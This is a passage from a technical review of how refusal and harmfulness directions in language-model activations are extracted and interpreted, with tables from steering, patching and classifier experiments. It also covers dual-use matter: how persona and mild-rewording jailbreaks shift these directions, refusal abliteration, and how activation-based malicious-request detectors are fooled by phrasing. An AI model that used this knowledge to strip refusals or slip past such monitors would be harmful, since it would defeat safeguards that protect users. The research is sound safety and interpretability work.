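A refusal vector recorded at a template token must come from a late enough layer, because the model needs several layers to work out its response there. When Mishra and colleagues computed the Latent Guard score one layer at a time, Π at the template token was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of the layers, began to rise about halfway through the network, and reached 0.23 to 0.26 in the last 30%. An early-layer vector from that token therefore encodes almost nothing about the model's decision, even though researchers usually look for refusal there.

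*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors from the two positions, using 300 harmful requests from AdvBench, a safety benchmark, and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. One vector was the difference of means at the last instruction token, and the other was the difference of means at the post-instruction token. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the two vectors were most similar around layer 12, then grew less similar until they were nearly perpendicular by layer 27. The choice of token therefore makes little difference to the vector at layer 12 but a large difference at layer 27, even with the same pairs.

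The similarity between the two vectors around layer 12 could come partly from the prompts. AdvBench requests and UltraChat conversations differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, and both vectors include those differences because they are computed from the same prompts. The similarity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents harm and refusal the same way at that layer.

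The low cosine similarity at layer 27 doesn't establish on its own that the vectors encode different concepts, because a model might represent a single concept along different directions at different tokens. The argument also needs tests of what the vectors do or predict, such as reply inversion and the comparison between models.

Chua and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly successful attacks on the models' safety training activated each vector at layer 27. Attacks that gave the model a persona activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction, as expected if the model represented the request as harmful and still answered. Attacks that rewrote the request in milder terms activated the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction. The two vectors therefore respond to different things, but the name "refusal direction" fits the second result poorly. The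 model answered those prompts even though the direction was active, so a high value at that layer doesn't guarantee a refusal.

The pattern across layers isn't universal either. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two vectors stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no strong peak in the middle. Chua and colleagues also examined Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models and found that the separation between the prompt vectors varied by family. They describe the separation as cleanest in Llama and Gemma and the vectors as more entangled in Mistral and Qwen, although this is hard to reconcile with Qwen's low cosines. When they extracted similar vectors from the replies, the separation was more consistent across the five families.

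### How harm feeds into refusal

If recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, the first should influence the second. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with pairs of requests that share much of their wording but differ in purpose. For example, a request for help planning how to embezzle money from an employer might be paired with a request for help planning how to manage the employer's money honestly. Subtracting the harmless requests' activations from the harmful ones' at the instruction token gives a harmfulness direction.

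In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, this direction separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. Its cosine with the refusal direction, taken from a later token, was only 0.16. But when Reblitz-Richardson built both directions at the instruction token, from contrasts that overlapped, the cosine was 0.977, so the two vectors were almost the same despite their different labels. In the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, the cosine was 0.49. These last two values were computed after rescaling each dimension, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first.

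Reblitz-Richardson also found that cosines between random directions can be much larger at the template token where the reply begins than the usual figure of about 0.03 for 4,096 dimensions. That figure assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but activations at this token varied in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models studied. For OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, 5% of random directions that matched this narrow spread had cosines above 0.41. A cosine of 0.3 between two vectors from this token is therefore weak evidence that they are related.

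#### Before the model learns to refuse

Ai2 also publishes versions of OLMo-3 from before its chat training, which offer another way to separate harm from refusal. A base model, trained only to predict text, can still process harmful and harmless prompts differently, but it hasn't yet been trained to refuse the harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson computed a vector from 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in the base model and compared it with the refusal direction of the finished chat model. The cosine was 0.155, about twice the chance level for that comparison. Noise can't explain the low value, because vectors from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

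Training also changes a model's other directions, but much less. Directions that distinguish morally loaded texts from neutral ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with their earlier versions. Most of the refusal direction in OLMo-3 therefore seems to come from chat training rather than from a representation of harm that the model already had.

An exploratory post from 2026, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, reports that harmfulness directions from late in the base model's initial training can steer the chat model modestly, while directions from any stage of the later training steer it much more effectively. This would fit a vector that first encodes harmfulness and then also encodes refusal after later training, though the experiment doesn't measure the two separately.

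#### Swapping activations between twins

Reblitz-Richardson used patching on OLMo-3 to find out what the refusal decision depends on. While the model processes one twin prompt, the researcher replaces part of its activations with the values from the other twin. If that part matters for refusal, the model's later activations should shift along the refusal direction. Replacing only the component along a chosen direction tests how much that direction contributes.

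In the first 23 pairs, replacing everything produced a shift of 0.083, while replacing only the component along the harmfulness direction produced a shift of 0.026. Replacing the components along three random directions produced almost nothing. So harmfulness affects refusal in this model, but the one harmfulness direction accounts for only about 31% of the full shift.

Reblitz-Richardson then asked whether the rest came from a broader sense of right and wrong. A second set of patches used up to 16 directions that distinguish moral from neutral texts. The table gives the share of the full effect that these patches reproduced, with refusal measured on 42 pairs of twins:

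| Number of moral directions patched | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off at about a quarter, while the harmfulness direction alone reached 33%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on perceived harm and not on moral content in general.

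The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is suggestive but not firm. A separate calculation put the difference between judgment and refusal at 0.21, but with 42 pairs, the confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The measurements are also of shifts in activations, not actual refusals, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most clearly ill-intentioned requests in a related test. In addition, about three quarters of the effect lies outside the moral directions. Some of this may be harm that those directions miss, but the twins still differ in some of their words, which could affect refusal directly.

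#### Differences between model families

The same kind of test gave a different result for Llama 3.1 8B, where refusal seems to depend on moral content more broadly. At layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgment, while the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral directions reproduced 54% and the harmfulness direction 38%, but 19 pairs were too few to tell which pattern applied. For GPT-OSS, the evidence so far is only correlational.

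The response also appears to be determined at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo-3. In Llama, replacing harmful content with harmless content before about layer 15 lowered the refusal signal, but doing so at layer 16 had no reliable effect. In OLMo-3, the same kind of replacement still lowered the signal at layer 16. The Llama result fits Chua and colleagues' finding that the vectors from the two tokens in that model are most similar around layer 12 and become less similar afterward. Perhaps information about harm affects the decision in the middle layers, and the two vectors no longer need to be similar after that. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

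The same harmful and harmless prompts can therefore yield a harmfulness vector or a refusal vector, depending on the token and layer. A token and layer that separate the two concepts in one model may not separate them in another, so researchers have to check which concept the vector encodes in the model they are using.

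## How much of the vector is topic or wording?

How much of the vector is topic or wording depends on the prompts, and nobody has measured a typical figure. It can be a large part when the harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets. In experiments with classifiers, familiar phrasing was often enough to get a harmless request classified as malicious. But models also represent harm in a way that doesn't depend on phrasing, so better-matched prompts should give a vector that contains less topic and wording.

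### Why the datasets differ in more than harm

Researchers who build a prompt contrast often take the harmful requests from a safety benchmark such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. A safety benchmark covers things a model should refuse to help with, such as weapons, fraud and hacking, while Alpaca covers everyday tasks such as editing a sentence or planning a meal. The two sets of prompts therefore differ in topic and vocabulary. They also differ in phrasing, because the prompts in a dataset often come from one team or procedure and tend to share sentence openings, formats and lengths.

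The prompts "Write a guide to forging a passport" and "Suggest three names for a bakery" differ in harmfulness, but also in subject, verb and the kind of answer required.

Maruyama and Pace, who wrote the exploratory post on OLMo, found that such differences are enough to separate the two sets almost completely. They subtracted the average activation on harmless Alpaca prompts from the average on harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They measured how well the resulting direction separated new prompts from the same two datasets using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

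The AUROC was about 0.9 or higher in the earliest saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, including one that had barely begun training. A model at that stage can't have learned what harm is, so the direction must have been picking up words or formatting. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words but with the same meaning, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The AUROC on the rewritten prompts then rose unevenly over training and was high in the finished chat model.

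These directions were differences of means, as most steering vectors are, so the result applies directly to steering vectors. It also means a vector can separate the harmful and harmless prompts it was built from almost perfectly without representing harm at all. The problem is worse for some concepts than others. A direction for true and false statements about cities started with a much lower AUROC and improved gradually, perhaps because that dataset had fewer shortcuts.

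### What classifiers learn from these datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied the same problem in classifiers. Other researchers had proposed detecting malicious requests with small classifiers trained on a model's activations, because these scored almost perfectly in tests. Wang and colleagues trained their classifiers on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt, using seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98% in every combination.

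The classifiers did much worse on harmful prompts from other datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on Alpaca and a set of harmful prompts called BeaverTailsEval flagged only 29% of the prompts in the safety benchmark HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, another safety benchmark. When ForbiddenQuestions replaced BeaverTailsEval in the training data, the classifier flagged 7.5% of HarmBench and 15% of AdvBench. Larger models did no better. With ForbiddenQuestions, the classifier for Llama 3.1 70B flagged about 0.5% of the prompts in each benchmark.

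Each of these scores is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier labeled malicious. Random guessing would flag about half, so scores this low mean the new harmful prompts looked more like Alpaca than like the harmful prompts in the training data.

To see how well a classifier could do using words alone, Wang and colleagues also trained a simple one that counted words and short phrases and never used the model's activations. When tested on the datasets it had trained on, it scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. The other classifiers could therefore have scored well without detecting harm, though this doesn't prove that they relied on words.

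#### Harmless prompts with harmful phrasing

The main experiment kept the phrasing of the harmful prompts and removed the harm. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In a second step, it paraphrased these cleaned prompts, which changed their phrasing but kept the harmless meaning. The classifiers in the table trained on Alpaca and the original harmful prompts:

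| Model and benchmark | Original test: labeled correctly | Cleaned: labeled harmless | Cleaned and paraphrased: labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
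| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The paper calls all three scores accuracy, which makes the middle one easy to misread. The cleaned prompts are harmless, so a score of 24.4% means that the classifier wrongly called 75.6% of them malicious. Across all combinations of models and datasets, the score on cleaned prompts ranged from 8% to 37%.

The score must count "harmless" labels, because Wang and colleagues interpret its recovery after paraphrasing as the classifiers correctly recognizing harmless content. In one passage, however, they predict that a classifier that understood harm would score lower on cleaned prompts. That would be true only if the score counted "malicious" labels, in which case the drop would suggest that the classifiers understood harm.

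The result for the cleaned prompts is strong evidence that the classifiers relied on something other than harm. Wang and colleagues call it an instructional pattern, meaning the structure and phrasing of the request. Two other types of classifier had the same problem, labeling only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts harmless in a test on Gemma 3 4B. The confound can also appear in models that haven't learned to refuse through safety training, since classifiers trained on the activations of base models transferred to AdvBench about as badly as those trained on the activations of chat models.

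The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. The classifiers may have recognized harmless content once the misleading phrasing was gone, or they may have labeled the paraphrases harmless because the wording was unfamiliar. The second explanation is plausible because the classifiers in the transfer test labeled most unfamiliar harmful prompts harmless. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would help distinguish the two. If the classifiers labeled those paraphrases harmless too, the recovery would be little evidence that they can recognize harm.

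#### Alarming words

The other shortcut Wang and colleagues describe is trigger words, which often appear in malicious requests. They tested the classifiers on the harmless part of XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". The classifiers labeled 40% to 80% of these requests as malicious. For comparison, classifiers in the transfer test made the same mistake on 5% to 21% of prompts from Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions.

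Alarming words are a likely reason for the difference, but XSTest prompts may also resemble harmful prompts in their phrasing. Replacing only the alarming words would test their effect more directly.

When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether each request was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and that the classifiers fail to use this understanding. This is plausible, but harmful wording and harmful intent occur together in those four datasets. The cleaned prompts and XSTest would have been a harder test of the models' judgment.

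### Harm stays readable when the phrasing matches

If phrasing misleads classifiers because it differs between the two sets, matching the phrasing should make them rely on something else. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested this in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* with a version of XSTest in which harmful and harmless prompts had similar wording and sentence structure. They wrote templates and filled each with a harmful or harmless action of about the same length.

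A classifier that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on these prompts, which is close to chance. The best linear classifier trained on the activations of Falcon-Mamba 7B had an AUROC of 0.99, and classifiers trained on three other internal quantities scored between 0.78 and 0.95. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention, so the exact figures may not apply to transformers such as Llama or Qwen.

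The prompts in a pair must differ in some of their words, because one request is harmful and the other is harmless. A classifier could therefore learn a list of harmful actions. To check for this, Bosco and Srinivasan trained on seven of XSTest's eight categories of harm and tested on the eighth, leaving out each category in turn. The average AUROC was still 0.95, though it fell to 0.78 for discrimination. The classifier had evidently learned more than a list of actions, but what it learned didn't apply equally well to every kind of harm.

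This result seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, but an invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca gives a prompt 2 points for being harmful and 3 points for being phrased like AdvBench. AdvBench prompts score 5 and Alpaca prompts score 0, so the classifier puts its cutoff halfway between them, at 2.5:

| Prompt | Points for harm | Points for phrasing | Score | Label |
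|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench prompt | 2 | 3 | 5 | Malicious |
| Same phrasing, harm removed | 0 | 3 | 3 | Malicious |
| Harm removed, then paraphrased | 0 | 0 | 0 | Harmless |
| Harmful request in unfamiliar phrasing | 2 | 0 | 2 | Harmless |

This classifier labels cleaned prompts malicious and their paraphrases harmless, and it misses harmful prompts from other datasets, as the real ones did. Yet it gives every AdvBench prompt a higher score than its cleaned version, so its AUROC on those two groups would be a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues counted labels, which depend on the cutoff, while Bosco and Srinivasan measured AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan also trained on matched prompts, where phrasing doesn't help tell harmful from harmless, so the classifier has to use the harm points.

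Maruyama and Pace provide some evidence that real vectors behave this way too. They tested their difference-of-means directions on Wang and colleagues' prompts, comparing the harmful originals with the cleaned versions. The AUROC was about 0.5 to 0.7 for the nearly untrained model and tended to rise with training. So the directions came to reflect some real difference in content, even though they were computed from badly matched datasets.

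With the paraphrased prompts, the AUROC was sometimes high even early in training, when the model couldn't yet have learned much about harm. Maruyama and Pace suggest that paraphrasing only the harmless prompts introduced a new difference in style. This is another reason to be cautious about the classifiers' recovery on the same prompts.

### From classifiers to steering vectors

A steering vector built from AdvBench and Alpaca will contain the difference in phrasing between the two datasets. The percentages in *False Sense of Security* don't measure how much of the vector is phrasing, because a classifier and a difference of means can weight the same confound differently, and a classifier's labels also depend on its cutoff.

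Cleaned prompts offer a way to estimate how much. Let H, C and A be the average activations on the harmful prompts, their cleaned versions and the Alpaca prompts. Then

v = H − A = (H − C) + (C − A)

The first part, H − C, is the effect of changing the content while keeping the phrasing. The second part, C − A, is whatever else separates the benchmark's prompts from Alpaca. The share of the vector that comes from the second part is

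share = (C − A)·v / (v·v)

In the invented example, if the scores were positions along v, this share would be 3/5, or 60%. Wang and colleagues didn't calculate it for real models, but they plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation. The harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fell close together, while prompts from other datasets formed separate groups. This suggests that H − C is small compared with the differences between datasets, but a plot of only those directions could easily hide a consistent difference in harm.

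Even an exact figure wouldn't separate harm from topic. Changing "bomb" to "bread" changes the request's topic as well as its harmfulness, and probably also whether the model refuses, so H − C would include all three changes. Separating harm from topic requires pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic.

Matching pairs on topic can make a vector cleaner, but it can also make it shorter or weaker, because much of its length may have come from the topic. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found, in a test on a single small model, that topic-matched pairs gave a much weaker vector than unmatched ones. So a strong effect doesn't show that a vector is free of topic. But an unbalanced topic can also ruin a vector's intended effect, as Xenos and colleagues found when they deliberately skewed their examples.

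### Do different kinds of harm share a direction?

The mix of subjects in the harmful set would hardly matter if vectors for different kinds of harm all pointed in the same direction. Maruyama and Pace compared seven categories in OLMo 3 7B: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, nonviolent crime, privacy violations and violence. For each category, they subtracted the average activation on Alpaca prompts from the average on 1,000 harmful prompts, all at the same middle layer.

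The seven directions overlapped but remained distinct, even after chat training. Those for drugs, financial crime, nonviolent crime and violence were fairly similar, and the privacy direction was the least like the others. Discrimination and hate speech usually fell in between. Chat training brought privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the direction for harm in general. A vector from a harmful set mostly about violence and crime would therefore represent privacy violations less well.

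The overlap isn't necessarily a shared idea of harm, either. All seven vectors subtract the same Alpaca average, so any general difference in style between BeaverTails and Alpaca appears in every one of them. Suppose that this style difference is a vector s, and that each category k adds its own part h_k:

v_k = s + h_k

If all these parts are perpendicular and have the same length, any two category vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though their harm-related parts have nothing in common. In OLMo, the same broad pattern of similarities was already visible in the nearly untrained model, which suggests that shared wording or format is part of the explanation. Training then rearranged the directions considerably, so the pattern in the finished model probably reflects more than wording or format. Using a separate, topic-matched set of harmless prompts for each category would give a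 better estimate of what the harms share.

### Can a vector track the kind of refusal instead of the topic?

Joad and colleagues compared vectors for 11 groups of requests that a model might decline. Some requests are unsafe, some ask for something the model can't do, and others are too vague to answer. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, although steering with any of them raised refusals by similar amounts. Since the groups might also have differed in topic, the researchers checked whether topic could explain the different directions.

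A language model labeled the subject of every request in the 11 groups, without being told which group a request came from. The labels were then merged into 18 broad subjects. The largest, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of the requests. Politics and law appeared in all 11 groups, while technology and health each appeared in 10.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that each group is about a single subject of its own, but topic could still have a large effect. If politics made up 30% of one group and 3% of another, it would appear in both and still make their vectors differ. The check also covered only the requests that the model should decline, not the harmless prompts they were contrasted with. If the subjects of those two sets differed, each vector could still encode a good deal about topic.

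#### Changing the refusal but keeping the subject

For a more direct test, Joad and colleagues took the 32 requests behind a vector and had a language model rewrite them. Each new version kept its subject but invited a different kind of refusal. They rebuilt the vector from the rewritten requests, added it to Gemma 2 9B and sorted the model's replies to 50 harmful prompts by the reason given for refusing. The table shows how many of the 50 replies gave the intended reason:

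| Original requests | Rewritten to invite | Reason counted | Without steering | With the rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A refusal because the model lacks the ability | Lack of ability | 6 | 26 |
| Unsafe | A refusal because the request is unclear | Unclear request | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe | A refusal because the model can't handle the format | Lack of ability | 6 | 5 |
| Unclear | A refusal on safety grounds | Safety | 26 | 33 |
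| Beyond the model's abilities | A refusal on safety grounds | Safety | 26 | 31 |
| In a format the model can't handle | A refusal on safety grounds | Safety | 26 | 30 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the vectors mainly track the reason for refusing, not the topic. The first row supports this, since the number of refusals that cited a lack of ability rose by 20. The other results are much weaker. Two counts fell slightly, and the three for safety refusals rose by only 4 to 7. If the counts with and without steering were independent samples, a difference of about 5 could easily arise by chance. Using the same 50 prompts for both probably reduces that uncertainty, but we can't tell by how much from the counts alone.

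The comparison also lacks an important control. The "before" counts come from the unsteered model, so they are the same whenever the counted reason is the same. Measuring the effect of rewriting would require comparing the rebuilt vector with the original vector on the same 50 prompts.

Such a comparison might well favor the researchers' conclusion, because without it the table could be understating the effect of rewriting. In a separate test on 25 harmful prompts, two of the original vectors for requests beyond Gemma's abilities made Gemma cite its limitations in every refusal. If those vectors did the same on the 50 prompts, they would produce no safety refusals, and the 30 or so from a rebuilt vector would be a large change. The apparent fall from 14 to 11 might even be an increase, if the original safety vector produced fewer than 11 refusals of that kind.

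A more basic problem is that rewriting a request can change how harmful it is. Turning an unsafe request into one the model is unable to fulfill may remove much of the harm, and turning an unclear request into an unsafe one adds harm. The rebuilt vector may therefore produce different refusals because it encodes a different level of harm rather than directly encoding a reason for refusing.

Joad and colleagues give an example in which the model's reason for not answering changes along with the wording of the request. Gemma refused on safety grounds when asked, "How can I erase evidence of a crime from a crime scene?" When a vaguer version asked how to get rid of "the stuff" before some unnamed people arrived, the model asked for clarification. The vaguer version left out the words that made the harm explicit.

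The researchers offer a similar explanation for the two rewrites that had little effect. They suggest that the model will keep giving a safety refusal to a request it recognizes as harmful, however the request is phrased. If so, those rewrites may never have changed the kind of refusal, and we can't tell from them whether such a change would alter the vector.

The experiment shows that a vector's effect can change a lot while the topics of its prompts stay the same, at least in one of the six cases. To show that the reason for refusing matters more than the topic, researchers would also need to change the topic while keeping the kind of refusal and the level of harm the same, and see how much the vector changes.

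## What does a vector from refusing and compliant replies encode?

A vector built from refusing and compliant replies encodes the decision to decline and anything else that differs between the two sets of replies. When both replies follow the same request, the topic and harmfulness of that request cancel out. Differences in opening words, tone, length and content remain in the vector, and a difference in how likely the model was to write each reply itself can also remain.

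### What cancels and what comes back

An activation depends only on the text up to its token. If two texts open with the same request, their activations are identical until the request ends, and subtracting them gives zero. A researcher therefore has to compute a completion contrast from activations at the reply's tokens.

Suppose the request is "Explain how tides work." One reply is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The other begins "Sure! Tides come from the pull of the Moon's gravity" and continues for three paragraphs. The researcher wants the difference between refusing and complying, but the refusal is also apologetic, short and made of stock phrases, while the answer is cheerful, long and specific to tides.

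Averaging over many different requests removes particular subjects, such as the Moon, from the vector but leaves the general difference between giving specific information and giving none. If the requests are harmful, their harmfulness cancels, but the compliant replies also contain harmful material, so the vector includes harm with a minus sign.

Reply length also affects the vector, though less obviously. If the researcher averages activations over all the tokens of each reply, the average for a ten-token refusal reflects the opening of a reply, while that for a 300-token answer mostly reflects the middle of an explanation. Cutting both replies to the same few tokens removes this difference, but it also removes most of the requested content from the compliant reply.

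Stock phrases are harder to remove because training can tie them to refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on replies that explained a safety concern without explicitly refusing. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every training reply made the models wrongly refuse more harmless requests. This was further training, not steering, but it suggests that a model can come to associate even a neutral phrase with refusing. In such a model, the directions for the phrase and for refusal might overlap even if the researcher chose the texts well.

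### Ready-made openings

Lee and colleagues avoid the problems of length and content with a template design that joins each of 100 harmless requests to short, ready-made openings. With 100 refusing and 100 compliant openings, this gives 10,000 texts on each side. Other researchers have since used the design to build refusal vectors as a baseline for their own methods, as Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) do in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*.

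To see what cancels, write the activation for request i with opening j as

h_ij = b + r_i + o_j + f_ij

where b is a shared base, r_i is the effect of the request, o_j is the effect of the opening, and f_ij is whatever depends on the combination of the two. Averaging each set and subtracting gives

v = (average o for refusals − average o for compliance) + (average f for refusals − average f for compliance)

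The base and the requests cancel completely, because each request occurs 100 times on each side. The vector can't encode how harmful a request is, and the requests are all harmless anyway.

The vector could still overlap with a harmfulness direction. When "I can't assist with that" follows a question about dark matter, the model might process the refusal as a sign that something was wrong with the question. That effect would be part of o or f and would stay in the vector. The reply inversion task that Zhao and colleagues used on prompt vectors could test for it.

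Phrasing is a more obvious problem. Kasliwal and colleagues print five openings of each kind. The refusals include "I must politely decline" and "I'm unable to proceed", while the compliant openings include "Sure! Allow me to" and "No doubt! I will". All five refusals start with "I" and have no exclamation mark, while all five compliant openings start with another word and have one. In this sample, exclamation marks and enthusiasm separate the two sides as completely as the decision to decline does. If the full lists are similar, the vector points away from cheerfulness as well as towards refusal.

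Having 10,000 texts on each side doesn't reduce the difference in tone, because they contain only 100 different openings. Adding requests would average out more of f but wouldn't change the openings. Including flat compliant openings ("Here is an explanation") and cheerful refusals ("No thanks!") would reduce the difference.

The way of computing the vector can also give phrasing more weight. Lee and colleagues use principal component analysis, while Kasliwal and colleagues describe their version as a difference of means in one place and as a principal component in another. Let d_k be the difference within pair k. If the researcher centers each pair on its own midpoint, the first principal component is the direction u, of length 1, that maximizes

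(average d · u)² + variance of (d_k · u)

A difference of means depends only on the average difference between the paired replies. The principal component also depends on how much the differences vary, so it can shift towards a feature of phrasing that changes a lot from pair to pair, even if that feature is equally common in refusing and compliant replies. The two methods agree closely when the average difference is large compared with this variation.

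Steered replies give a little evidence that the template vector encodes more than a set of opening words. Lee and colleagues added it to Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B and asked for two countries that use the euro. The model replied that, as an AI language model, it was unable to provide the information because of its capabilities. When asked for a harmful story with the same vector added, the model refused, and the refusal cited inappropriate content. Neither reply starts with any of the five published refusals, and the reason changes with the request. But these are only two examples, and the full list of 100 refusals may include the phrase "As an AI language model".

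Kasliwal and colleagues found that adding this vector on every prompt made six models refuse between 22% and 68% of harmless prompts, compared with about 1% without steering. This doesn't show what the vector encodes, because a vector for perceived harm would also have raised refusals of harmless prompts.

### Contrasts between longer replies

Chua and colleagues built vectors from longer stretches of text, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. They used three kinds of reply: benign replies to harmless requests, harmful replies to harmful requests, and refusals of harmful requests. The two vectors are

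v_harm = average on harmful replies − average on benign replies

v_refusal = average on refusals − average on harmful replies

The harmful replies appear in both formulas with opposite signs. The refusal vector therefore subtracts harmful content as well as adding refusal, and this should push the two vectors apart. A simple version of the additive model gives each average an amount of three properties, with perpendicular directions of length 1:

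| Replies | Harmful request | Harmful content in the reply | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Then v_harm is (1, 1, 0) and v_refusal is (0, −1, 1). Their cosine is −1/(√2 · √2), or −0.5. It has this value whenever the three averages are equally distant from one another, whatever the properties are. The averages then form an equilateral triangle, and the path from benign to harmful to refusing turns 120 degrees at the harmful average.

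The measured cosines are positive. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. The values for Qwen2.5 7B are in the last row here, below the comparison with the vectors from the prompt:

| Vectors compared in Qwen2.5 7B | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the prompt and harm from the reply | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal from the prompt and refusal from the reply | 0.10 | 0.30 |
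| Harm from the reply and refusal from the reply | 0.42 | 0.69 |

In Qwen, the reply's refusal vector is more similar to the reply's harm vector than to the refusal vector from the prompt. Chua and colleagues describe the separation between harm and refusal in replies as consistent across five model families, which is hard to reconcile with a cosine of 0.69. Depth may partly explain this, because Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and Llama has 32, so layer 27 is at or near the end of the network in Qwen. But Chua and colleagues also say that the pattern in Qwen is similar at layers 21 to 24.

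A positive cosine means the harmful replies lie partly between the benign replies and the refusals. If the two vectors had equal lengths and a cosine of 0.69, the refusals would be about 1.84 times as far from the benign replies as the harmful replies are. Some property must therefore increase from benign replies to harmful replies to refusals, by enough to outweigh the harmful content that the refusal vector subtracts. The model might represent a request as more harmful while refusing it than while answering it. A difference in style could have the same effect, and we can't tell from the cosines which explanation is right.

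The positive cosine also implies that harmful replies score higher on the refusal vector than benign ones, on average, so a high score on this vector is compatible with a model that is complying. This affects how to read another result from Chua and colleagues, who examined replies after successful attacks on the models' safety training. For two of the three attacks, the activations scored high on both reply vectors, which Chua and colleagues interpret as the model recognizing harmful content while writing it.

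Their sample replies also differ in other ways. The harmful one begins with "Sure, here is", the benign one goes straight into books on Roman history, and the refusal is "I cannot help with that request." So "Sure" may contribute positively to the harm vector and negatively to the refusal vector. The sample refusal is also much shorter than 32 tokens, and if most refusals were like it, the averages would cover different amounts of text. The request can vary too, since the example allows the refusal to be a reply to a different harmful instruction. Topic would then cancel out only if the two sets of instructions had a similar mix of topics.

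### Reading before or during the reply

The low cosines between prompt and reply vectors in Qwen suggest that the model's activations when it is preparing to refuse are quite different from those partway through a refusal. Braun found something similar when he built steering vectors from the same datasets with different prompt formats. Some formats contained an answer, and he read the activation at that answer. Others stopped just before it. Cosines ranged from 0.25 to 0.86 among vectors read at an answer and from 0.32 to 0.44 among those read just before one. The lowest value overall, 0.07, must therefore come from comparing vectors of different types. Braun attributes the difference to the separate computations needed to choose an answer and to choose what follows it.

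A researcher can avoid the wording of replies by reading activations before the reply begins. Kwon and colleagues do this in their behaviour-sorted contrast, which they read at the last token of the chat template. But the requests then have to differ, because activations before the reply depend only on the prompt. An identical request produces the same activations even if the model refuses it on one run and answers it on another. Reading during the reply allows the request to stay the same, but the wording of the replies then differs.

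### Replies the model would not have written

A chat model seldom refuses harmless requests or answers harmful ones, so researchers often have to supply at least one side of a completion contrast. We don't have a direct comparison between refusal vectors built from a model's own replies and ones built from supplied replies, but related experiments suggest that the source of the replies matters.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read replies to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. Each model predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own text. The gap was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap, so the effect seems to come from chat training.

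G. and Lindsey also found a difference in activations when a chat model read conversations containing either its own replies or a smaller Qwen model's, in the same chat format. They grouped the activations by how unlikely the model had rated the latest token and by how uncertain its next prediction was. The group averages for the two kinds of conversation varied along nearly perpendicular directions. This result concerns how the model represents these two quantities, not refusal, so it doesn't show how much a refusal vector's direction would change. It suggests, though, that a contrast between supplied refusals and the model's own answers would contain more than refusal.

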